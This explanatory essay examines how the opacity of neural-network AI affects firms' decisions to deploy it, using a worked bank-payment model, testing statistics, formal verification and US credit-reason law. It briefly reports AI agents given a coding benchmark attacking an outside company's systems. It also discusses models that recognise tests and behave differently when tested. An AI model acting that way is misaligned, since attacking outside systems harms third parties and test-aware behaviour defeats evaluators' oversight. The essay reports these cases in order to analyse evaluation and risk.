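# How limited understanding of AI models affects their deployment, adoption and investment

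## What is not understood about AI models and why it could slow their use

Most artificial intelligence (AI) products in use today run on neural networks, very large mathematical functions that acquire their behaviour from training on data. Developers can measure how well a network performs, but they cannot explain in detail why it gave a particular answer. This is usually called opacity. Because of it, a bank or a hospital might refuse to use a model, have an employee check every result, or spend less on AI than it otherwise would. Opacity might also have no effect on its decisions. The effect could differ between adoption (the share of firms, workers or tasks that use AI), autonomy (how much a system may do without a person approving it) and investment in building new models, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

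Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in an April 2025 essay that opacity holds AI back. *The Urgency of Interpretability* starts by contrasting AI with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, and another programmer can find those lines of code and change them. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has no such lines. Its developers choose the general layout of the calculation, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, "You're sort of growing it."

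Developers have every number in a model and can rerun any of its calculations, so the problem is not secrecy. They cannot translate the arithmetic into reasons. When a model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose certain words, or why it "occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate". Those unexplained mistakes are what cost buyers money.

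### Interpretability, explanation, disclosure and reliability

People who ask for understandable AI may want any of several things, and a supplier can deliver one without the others. For example, a bank might use a model to assess loans.

Interpretability means understanding the internal workings that produce a model's behaviour. With that understanding, a bank whose model refused an application would know which calculations inside the network led to the refusal, and which other applications would trigger the same calculations. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes the field's aim in *On optimism for interpretability* as knowing how networks process information and "why they produce specific outputs".

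An explanation is a stated reason for one output. It can be simple. In credit scoring, Jessica Newman notes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, it may be enough to tell a customer that a late payment lowered their score. But an explanation can be produced after the output, by a separate method or by the model itself, and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's calculation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods can generate plausible-looking explanations of networks filled with random numbers, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods identified "active" brain regions. The warning applies as much to the field's own tools as to the reasons a bank might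 give a customer.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is becoming less dependable as an explanation of what the models do, though it seems the easiest one to get. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

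Disclosure is what a developer publishes about how it built and tested a model. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even a complete account of the training data and procedure would not explain what the numbers inside the network mean.

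Measured reliability is how often a model's outputs turn out to be right, and testers can determine it without looking inside the model. VandeHei and Allen write that laboratories test a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. A bank could find that its model predicts defaults extremely well without knowing how, or it could have a scoring formula that every clerk understands but that predicts badly.

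### How far interpretability has come

In the April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have something like a medical scan that could diagnose faults in even very advanced models.

The optimism rested on a method for finding individual concepts inside a network. A network contains units called neurons, each of which performs one small step of the calculation, and in language models most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each stood for a single concept, which they named features. Anthropic's 2023 post *Decomposing language models into understandable components* showed that artificially activating a feature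 changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways. In 2025, Amodei reported more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, though he guessed that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. His team had also traced some chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Dallas, which activated one for Texas. The Texas feature and "capital" together led to the answer, Austin.

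Over the following twenty months, two of the leading teams adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems it could solve and measure. Nanda, who leads the team, had already said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", though he insisted that partial understanding had proved useful. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from trying to decompose networks completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction partly because models had attacked real computer systems during tests and investigators wanted to know why.

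Findings from the autumn of 2026 suggest otherwise. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, one of the researchers who first reported the jumble, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough number, which depends on the threshold for counting weak responses and on what counts as "one thing".

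Other work gives the idea some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found in January that a model's own neurons do as well as autoencoder features at breaking its computation into few active parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92% or so of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model using these descriptions could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output, whereas most earlier work studied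 what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is probably not worth much to the bank so far, because labelling every part falls far short of explaining what the parts did together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the companion paper's error limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at one step. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone would still have to reduce hundreds of thousands of contributions to a reason for each word, without inventing one. The same group plans a direct test of the 90% figure. It is also unclear how much of this applies to the models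 that companies buy, because the laboratories keep their designs private (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

The practical results are also mixed. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor uncover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post quoted by VandeHei and Allen that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques. His comments suggest that Anthropic is not close to detecting most model problems reliably.

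### The claim that opacity keeps AI out of some markets

Amodei argues that AI systems are "simply not used in many applications", such as high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, because developers cannot put firm bounds on what a model might do, and even a few errors could do great harm. He says better interpretability could greatly improve the ability to bound possible errors. Some uses also face legal barriers. Lenders must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, so Amodei calls opacity there "literally a legal blocker".

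The argument about finance and safety concerns the range of possible errors rather than their frequency. An office can plan for a model that misfiles one letter in a hundred. A model that makes one bad trade in a hundred thousand is far more accurate, but the decision to use it is harder if nobody can say how bad that trade might be. This argument is sensible, but it depends on two further conditions. First, the firm must have no cheaper way to limit the damage. Many firms do have one: they can cap the size of a trade or require a person to approve it, without understanding the network. Second, interpretability must be able to supply the limit, and the field's own leaders doubt that it can. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model has a problem, "but failure to do so tells us little". A bound on errors is a claim that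 some problem is absent. Amodei could therefore be right about why firms hold back but wrong about what would persuade them to use the models.

The mortgage argument, by contrast, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, because the lender must give a reason for its decision. The lender might be able to do that without deeply understanding the network, depending on what the law requires.

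Amodei gives no figures for any of this and names no firm that turned a model down. Because Anthropic sells AI, he has little to gain from saying that it is unfit for parts of finance, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. But he has more to gain if Anthropic can also sell the remedy. The company invests in interpretability start-ups and, according to the same essay, will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", above all in industries where explaining decisions is especially valuable. Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, has a similar stake in favourable findings about neurons.

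### Reliability without understanding, and use without caution

Many people would reply that buyers need a model that works and don't need to know how it works. Firms hire employees without being able to see how their brains work, and judge them on their record. If that comparison is right, spending on testing will do more for adoption than spending on interpretability.

Newman thinks that understanding AI models may be necessary for trust but will not create it without testing, evaluation and accountability. She cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them to help their own engineers find faults, not to win customers' trust. She also recalls that a simple algorithm gave students in England exam grades based partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students could see how it worked, but they still protested in the streets.

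In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts compares sceptics who say the field can do without such theories to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. This is a persuasive defence of the research, but it is less relevant to buyers, who are more like drivers who only want to know that the bridge will stand. They can rely on past performance if it is a good guide to the next crossing, but with AI that is sometimes in doubt. VandeHei and Allen recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents given a coding benchmark to solve instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which nobody could have predicted from a benchmark score.

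The incident also suggests that opacity may lead to too much use of AI, a possibility both camps tend to overlook. Opacity hides faults from buyers as well as developers, and buyers will not hold back because of a fault they cannot see. Amodei comes close to this point when he complains that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the risks, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. Opacity has not stopped developers from releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", in a post VandeHei and Allen cite. The release does not show that use is excessive, because judging that would require some idea of how much use a well-informed buyer would choose. But if this account is right, better interpretability could reduce the use of AI, at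 least until developers had fixed the faults it revealed.

To decide between these views, a seller would have to offer the same model, with the same measured accuracy, to two groups of buyers and give only one group a sound explanation of how it works. Any difference in how many bought it, how much they let it decide or what they paid would be the effect of opacity. Markets hardly ever provide such a comparison, and looser ones are easy to misread. If banks use AI more cautiously than advertising agencies do, opacity may be the cause, but banks also face bigger losses and stricter regulators. Comparing a neural network with a scoring formula that anyone can follow is also flawed, because the two will usually differ in accuracy too.

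Even the ideal experiment would be hard to interpret, because engineers who understand a model will use what they know to repair it, and it will then no longer be equally accurate. Many buyers might choose the repaired version because it works better, without caring how it works. Goodfire lists among its projects an October 2025 deployment at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, of interpretability tools that detect personal data in text. A customer can judge such a detector by how much personal data it catches. Such sales are a good argument for funding interpretability research, but they are not evidence that buyers had been holding back because they could not see how the model worked.

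## How unmeasured failure risk changes the decision to deploy

A firm deciding whether to use an AI model often has to weigh a small gain on almost every case against a rare but very large loss. It can compare the two with simple arithmetic if it knows how often the loss will occur, but if nobody can say what makes the model fail, the firm has to guess how often that will be.

### A bank with three choices

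Suppose a bank wants a model to read payment instructions from business customers and release the payments. Each payment the model handles saves the bank $5 (b). With probability p, the model misreads the instruction and sends the money to the wrong account, and the bank loses $2 million (L). For $3 a payment (c), a clerk can check each payment against the instruction before the money leaves, which catches 90% of these failures (d). The figures are invented, and they leave out smaller errors.

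The bank gains nothing if it doesn't use the model. If it uses the model without review, it earns b − pL per payment on average. If a clerk reviews each payment, it earns b − c − (1 − d)pL on average, because it pays the clerk every time and still bears the losses from failures the clerk misses.

| Failure rate (p) | Unused | Used alone | Used with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $0 | $3.00 | $1.80 | Alone |
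| 5 in a million | $0 | −$5.00 | $1.00 | With review |
| 20 in a million | $0 | −$35.00 | −$2.00 | Unused |

Review is worth paying for when the losses it prevents, dpL, exceed the clerk's cost, which happens when p is above c/(dL), or about 1.7 in a million. Reviewed use stops being worthwhile when losses from the failures the clerk misses equal the $2 left after paying the clerk, which happens when p reaches (b − c)/((1 − d)L), or 10 in a million. A model that is right 99.999% of the time fails 10 times in a million, so a bank with these costs would gain nothing by using it, even with a clerk checking every payment.

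*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, subtracts the expected cost of failures, reviews and retries from the value of the work. For failures that nobody can price, it sets a limit on their probability, however profitable the system is. A bank might treat a leak of customers' private data this way. It would then care less about estimating the average failure rate than about showing that the rate is below the limit, which is much harder.

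### Not knowing the failure rate

Now suppose the bank knows only that p is either 1 or 20 in a million. For example, the model might misread one unusual type of instruction, and nobody can tell from its workings whether it does.

If the good and bad cases are equally likely, the average failure rate is 10.5 in a million. Using the model alone would lose an average of $16 a payment and using it with review would lose 10 cents, so the bank leaves it unused. If the bank knew the true failure rate, p, it would use the model alone in the good case, earning $3 a payment, and leave it unused in the bad case, for an average gain of $1.50 a payment. This is the value of information, the most the bank should spend per payment to learn p before it decides. If the bank does not know p because the model is opaque, $1.50 a payment is also the cost of opacity to the bank.

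If the odds are 90:10 in favour of the good rate, the average failure rate falls to 2.9 in a million. Using the model alone would still lose the bank 80 cents a payment, but using it with a clerk's review would earn $1.42. Knowing the true rate would raise this to $2.70, so the information is worth $1.28 a payment. The bank now uses the model, and most of the cost of not knowing the rate comes from paying for the clerk's review, which it would not need if it knew that the rate was low.

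| Odds of the good rate | Best choice | Average gain | Gain if p were known | Value of knowing p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | Unused | $0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 60:40 | With review | $0.28 | $1.80 | $1.52 |
| 90:10 | With review | $1.42 | $2.70 | $1.28 |
| 98:2 | Alone | $2.24 | $2.94 | $0.70 |

The bank starts to use the model with review once it is about 53% confident of the good rate, but it needs more than 96% confidence to let the model work alone. Between those levels, opacity limits the model's autonomy without preventing adoption, which would fit financial firms that let AI recommend but not act. A survey that recorded only whether the bank used AI would miss that the bank reviews the model's work at 60% confidence but not at 98%.

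The bank would make the same choice if it knew for certain that p was 10.5 in a million, so its choice does not show that uncertainty itself deters firms. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the possibility of the bad rate matters because it raises the average rate, and the spread around that average makes no difference to a one-off decision. A bank that could not survive a $2 million loss would be more cautious. Knowing the true rate is still useful to firms with very different stakes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) finds that, in a simpler case where review prevents the whole loss, no forecast leads to lower avoidable expense than the true probability of a fault, whatever the ratio of review cost to loss.

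### What review costs and how much it catches

The verification cost, meaning the time and money needed to check an output, largely determines whether opacity prevents a model's use or only limits its autonomy. If the clerk cost $5 or more per payment, review would never be worth the expense, and the bank would have to choose between giving the model full autonomy and not using it. At 90:10 odds, the bank would not use it.

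*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of a model's output people need to check, using four models in three set-ups on six document-heavy jobs of the kind that financial firms do every day, such as extracting terms from fund documents. When the model only did the task, people had to check 100% of its output because they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. When the model also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, with a target of no more than 1% of errors remaining. Of 20 configurations, 17 met that target. Having the model recheck its own work cut the share to 44%, but the work took 2.3 times as long as in the first set-up and only 16 of 20 configurations met the target.

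Ahuja concludes that the value of such a tool depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output a person must still check. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 passed a one-off demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that also covered consistency, citations and how useful the stated confidence was. But inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures that followed a successful demonstration, so ordinary errors explain much of the gap. The study was small, and most of its documents were synthetic.

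The bank could not halve its number of clerks based on the paper's results. A 1% error target is a thousand times looser than 10 in a million, and when the models summarised long documents, the stated confidence separated right claims from wrong ones barely better than chance.

With a better signal, the bank could send only the riskiest payments to a clerk. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a firm with limited review capacity should first review the cases where it expects the largest saving, so each extra review is worth no more than the one before. Partial review can make sense even when the cases look alike. In a conceptual model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, so removing the last few reviews adds the most harm. If the harm from an unreviewed action is a third of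 the cost of reviewing it, the best policy in the book's example is to review about a fifth of actions.

All of this depends on reviewers catching most failures. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human who checks the video can stop the error even though nobody foresaw it, whereas an autonomous weapon might already have fired. But they warn that people may be too slow to intervene or defer to the machine.

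The bank's result is quite sensitive to the share of failures its clerks catch. If they catch 80% instead of 90%, the highest failure rate at which reviewed use pays falls from 10 in a million to 5. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in businesses, similarly lowered its assumed success rate for human review from 90% to 80%. The average share of cases that went to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies tested met their reliability targets on paper by sending every case to review, which amounts to not deploying the AI.

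Even 80% may be optimistic for very rare failures. At 10 failures in a million, a clerk who checks 50,000 payments a year would see one about every two years. *Three Ceilings* (2026) models how such rare failures could affect reviewers' skill. In the model, reviewers learn only from the AI's failures and lose skill when they aren't reviewing, so as the AI becomes more reliable, they must review a larger share of cases to stay competent. This result is theoretical, but the clerk's situation is plausible.

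Clerks can also introduce errors into correct payments. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this with a rule that review pays only if the model's error probability exceeds the error probability after review plus c/L, the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If the bank's clerks turned one correct payment in a million into a $2 million mistake, that would cost an average of $2 a payment and eliminate the gain from reviewed use.

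### What testing can settle

The bank could test the model on past payments whose correct handling it knows. If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

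Used alone, the model breaks even at 2.5 failures per million, so it takes about 1.2 million representative tests without a failure to show that it does at least that well. Showing that it does better alone than with review takes 1.8 million such tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, applies the same rule but needs only a few hundred runs per condition, because it only has to show that the probability of damage is below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars and medical devices.

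Even a good model, with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, has only about a 30% chance of getting through 1.2 million tests without a failure. If a clerk has to mark each test for $3, the testing costs $3.6 million. Even if the results settled the question completely and that information were worth $1.50 a payment, it would take 2.4 million payments to recover the cost. The marking also has to be extremely accurate. Ahuja found that one answer key in the document study was wrong. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key.

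The bank needs far fewer tests if it knows that p is either 1 or 20 in a million. Each success makes the lower rate slightly more likely. Starting from even odds, about 5,500 tests without a failure would justify using the model with review, and about 174,000 would justify using it alone. Fewer tests are enough because the bank has ruled out every other failure rate in advance, which seems hard to do without some understanding of how the model might fail.

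These calculations assume that the tests resemble the real work. Suppose 1% of real payments arrive in a new format that the tests did not include, and the model misreads one in a thousand of those payments. This alone produces 10 failures per million payments, and no number of tests on the old formats would reveal it. The tests may also not be independent. If the bank makes 1.2 million tests by rewording 12,000 instructions a hundred times each, and the wording never affects whether the model fails, it has the equivalent of only 12,000 independent tests. The upper bound on p is then 250 in a million.

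*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines these assumptions for a different type of test, in which developers check whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task in several steps. A "clean sheet" means that the agent failed at every step in every trial. How much risk this result rules out depends on whether the agent would keep its progress after a failure in practice. If a task has four steps, with ten failed trials each, and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, developers can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

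Their guarantee also requires that the agent's chance of success at each step in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this requirement, which they call the transport assumption. Average success rates are not enough for the guarantee, because attempts can share a hidden cause. If an agent succeeds only under a condition that is present one time in a thousand, and then succeeds at every step, it completes a two-step task one time in a thousand. Multiplying the average success rates of the two steps would give one in a million. A hidden condition could also make many of the bank's payments fail on the same day.

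The assumption that test results predict behaviour in deployment fails most completely if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does. Its record then measures only how it behaves when tested, and running ten times as many tests measures that behaviour more precisely without showing how the model behaves in deployment. Testers can make the tests more realistic, but they can't tell from the outputs alone whether the model still recognised them as tests.

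### What interpretability would add

Interpretability could provide evidence that a record of outputs does not contain. Researchers might check whether the model processes an instruction using the same internal steps in tests and in live use, or whether some part of the model responds to signs that it is being tested. They might also identify which inputs trigger a failure, so the bank could focus its tests on them.

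A clean audit of a model's internals would not be conclusive, as Nanda warned, but it could still be worth something. In this example, an imperfect audit helps the bank more in deciding whether to start reviewed use than in deciding whether to remove the clerk. Suppose the audit finds the fault in half of the bad models and never raises a false alarm. If the odds start even, a clean audit raises the probability of the good rate to two-thirds, and the bank begins reviewed use. The audit is worth 40 cents a payment, compared with $1.50 for certainty. If the odds start at 90:10, a clean audit raises the probability to about 95%, which is just too low to remove the clerk, and the audit is worth only 10 cents. Before the bank could let the model work alone, the audit would have to find the fault in about two-thirds of bad models, and the bank would need good evidence that it did.

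### Limits and monitoring

Letting the model release only payments below $100,000, and leaving the rest to staff, would be much cheaper for the bank than understanding the model. If the worst loss is $100,000, the bank earns $3 a payment by using the model alone, even at the bad failure rate, compared with $1.80 under review. Using the model alone is then the best choice at either failure rate, so the bank gains nothing from knowing p. Opacity now costs the bank the money it could have saved by automating larger payments.

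A cap on the amount works because it limits the damage whatever the cause. Limits on the circumstances of use are harder to set, and Wood and Rebera point out that a firm may be unable to set sensible ones for an opaque system because "users may not even know what mistakes could occur".

Monitoring lets the bank use the model alone and stop after the first failure, instead of making one decision and keeping to it. At the bad rate, the first failure comes after 50,000 payments on average, when the bank has saved $250,000 and loses $2 million. At the good rate, the bank saves $5 million on average before losing the $2 million. If the two rates are equally likely, this plan gains $625,000 on average, even though the bank would do better to leave the model unused if it could decide only once. But the bank has to be able to absorb the loss, and it must expect to process about 875,000 payments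 to break even. Large firms may therefore be able to experiment with an opaque model that small firms should avoid. Monitoring is even more valuable if it can detect problems before the money leaves.

### Proof instead of understanding

For some software, a mathematical proof can replace both understanding and testing. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a proof checker mechanically verifies a proof that the program meets it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs because the checker will reject any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The buyer has to trust the checker, which is small and well studied, but doesn't need to know how the model works.

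Formal verification of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The team converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on unusual inputs, into specifications, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A proof checker can verify them without anyone having to read them.

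A proof rules out a type of failure for every input it covers, which 1.2 million tests cannot do. But its coverage can be narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees concern crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks at 239 specified entry points. They hold for inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a particular processor type and operating system. A library could meet all these guarantees and still calculate the wrong answer.

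Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but independent figures support their claim. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using another team's published method. On simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. About 95% of those contained no formal statement of what their result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a definition in the specification. The researchers caution that a guarantee without such a reference can still be meaningful. Their own system requires the reference,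 and 11–15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

The bank could use proofs for the software around the model, for example to show that the payment system never exceeds the $100,000 cap or pays the same invoice twice, whatever the model outputs. But nobody knows how to specify exactly what counts as understanding a customer's letter, so the bank could not prove that the model had done so.

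### The value of waiting

If a firm cannot undo a decision to deploy a model, it may do better to wait for more information, even if deploying now looks profitable. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

Suppose the bank puts the odds at 60:40, so reviewed use earns an average of 28 cents a payment. It plans over ten years and expects outside research to reveal the true failure rate after the first. If it can drop the model at any time, it should start immediately. For each payment it handles per year, it earns an average of 28 cents in the first year and $1.80 in each of the next nine, for a total of $16.48.

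Now suppose that adopting the model means closing the office that processes payments by hand, and that the bank cannot reopen it. If the failure rate is high, the bank must keep using the model with review, at a loss of $2 a payment. Its average gain in the final nine years falls to $1, for a total of $9.28. Waiting a year is better, because the bank earns nothing that year but can then choose knowing the failure rate, for a total of $16.20. The same reasoning applies to a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

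Waiting helps only if the bank can get the information without using the model itself. If each bank waits for the others to try it first, none of them learns anything. With these figures, waiting beats an irreversible commitment only if the information arrives within about seven years. In April 2025, Amodei forecast that a reliable diagnostic scan for AI models was five to ten years away.

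## Laws that require reasons for automated decisions

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a mortgage must give specific reasons. Amodei probably had this duty in mind when he called opacity "literally a legal blocker", but it is narrower than his phrase suggests, because the lender only has to name the facts that counted against the applicant. With an ordinary credit-scoring model, the lender can usually find these facts by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, without understanding how it works inside. European law goes further, but it doesn't require an explanation of every step of the calculation either.

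### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. A lender cannot just cite internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains what counts as a reason in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason,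 the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a decision, but not to explain how their model works. The reasons must still be the real ones, so a lender with an opaque model needs a way to find out which factors affected the model's output. It can't just pass on the main factors behind a credit score bought from another company.

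A lender must still give reasons when a person makes the final decision. If an application falls into a grey band between approval and refusal and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must cover both the factors the model scored and those the employee reviewed. A lender that approves a loan on the terms requested doesn't have to explain why. The rule applies only to credit, so it doesn't prevent firms from using AI for trading or bookkeeping.

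In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed in a circular that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use "complex algorithms". Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that picked reasons from the checklist on the regulation's sample forms. In it, as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, the agency warned that "overly broad" or vague reasons break the law. The warning matters most for models that use unusual data, because the checklist may not include a suitable reason.

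The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. In a notice quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in effect, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. Lenders may face less pressure from the federal government, though the law firm Venable pointed out in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that other regulators, private plaintiffs and courts may have adopted the positions the CFPB had dropped.

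### Finding the reasons with Shapley values

A traditional scorecard gives each factor a number of points and adds them up, so the lender can see where an applicant fell short. In a complex model, the effect of a short credit history may depend on income, debts and other factors, and in that case no factor has points of its own. Lenders can still assign points to each factor using Shapley values, a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members.

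Let v(S) be the model's score when the factors in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have a typical applicant's values. The contribution of factor i is the change in the score when i switches from the typical value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the n factors could be switched:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out factor i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. With four factors, there are 24 possible orders but only 16 combinations to score. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the typical one. The lender only needs to run the model repeatedly, so the method works even if nobody understands the model.

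Suppose a typical applicant scores 650, the lender refuses anyone below 620, and one applicant scores 590. The contributions to the 60-point difference are −35 for heavy use of existing credit, −20 for a short credit history, −10 for recent enquiries by other lenders and +5 for income. The notice would list the first three factors. It would leave out income, which raised the applicant's score, and it would not have to include any numbers.

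An applicant who reads this notice to find out how to get the loan could easily be misled. The contributions explain a 60-point gap from the typical applicant, but the applicant missed the cutoff by only 30 points. The notice lists credit use, credit history and number of enquiries as reasons. If the model simply adds up points, bringing credit use alone to the typical level would raise the score to 625, which is enough. A typical credit history alone would raise it only to 610, and a typical number of enquiries only to 600.

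The same contributions could come from a model in which the factors interact. Suppose heavy credit use alone lowers the score by 15 points, a short history alone doesn't lower it, and having both lowers it by another 40. The Shapley method splits the 40 points equally, so credit use again gets −35 and history −20. But with a typical history, the applicant would avoid the whole 40-point penalty and score 630. The two lenders would send identical notices, even though a typical history would have got the applicant the loan from this lender but not from the one whose model adds up points.

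The result also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the lender may use the average of all applicants or those who scored at or just above the cutoff. Suppose the model adds up points, and people who barely qualify are typical except that they also use a lot of credit, which lowers their scores by 30 points to 620.

| Factor | Compared with all applicants (650) | Compared with those who barely qualified (620) |
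|---|---|---|
| Credit use | −35 | −5 |
| Credit history | −20 | −20 |
| Recent enquiries | −10 | −10 |
| Income | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −60 | −30 |

Credit use falls from the most important of the three reasons to the least. For the same model and applicant, a lender that gave only two reasons would name credit use and credit history under one method, and credit history and enquiries under the other.

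Contributions also describe only the model, so a large negative number for recent enquiries does not mean that enquiries cause people to default. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that such methods highlight correlations rather than causes, and cites research in which different explanation methods contradicted each other about the same output. The contradictions are the bigger problem for refusal notices, because the lender only has to report what the model used, whether or not it causes default. If two methods disagree about what the model used, at least one of the resulting notices may be inaccurate. Tran calls after-the-fact explanations "legally fragile" when firms rely on them for compliance.

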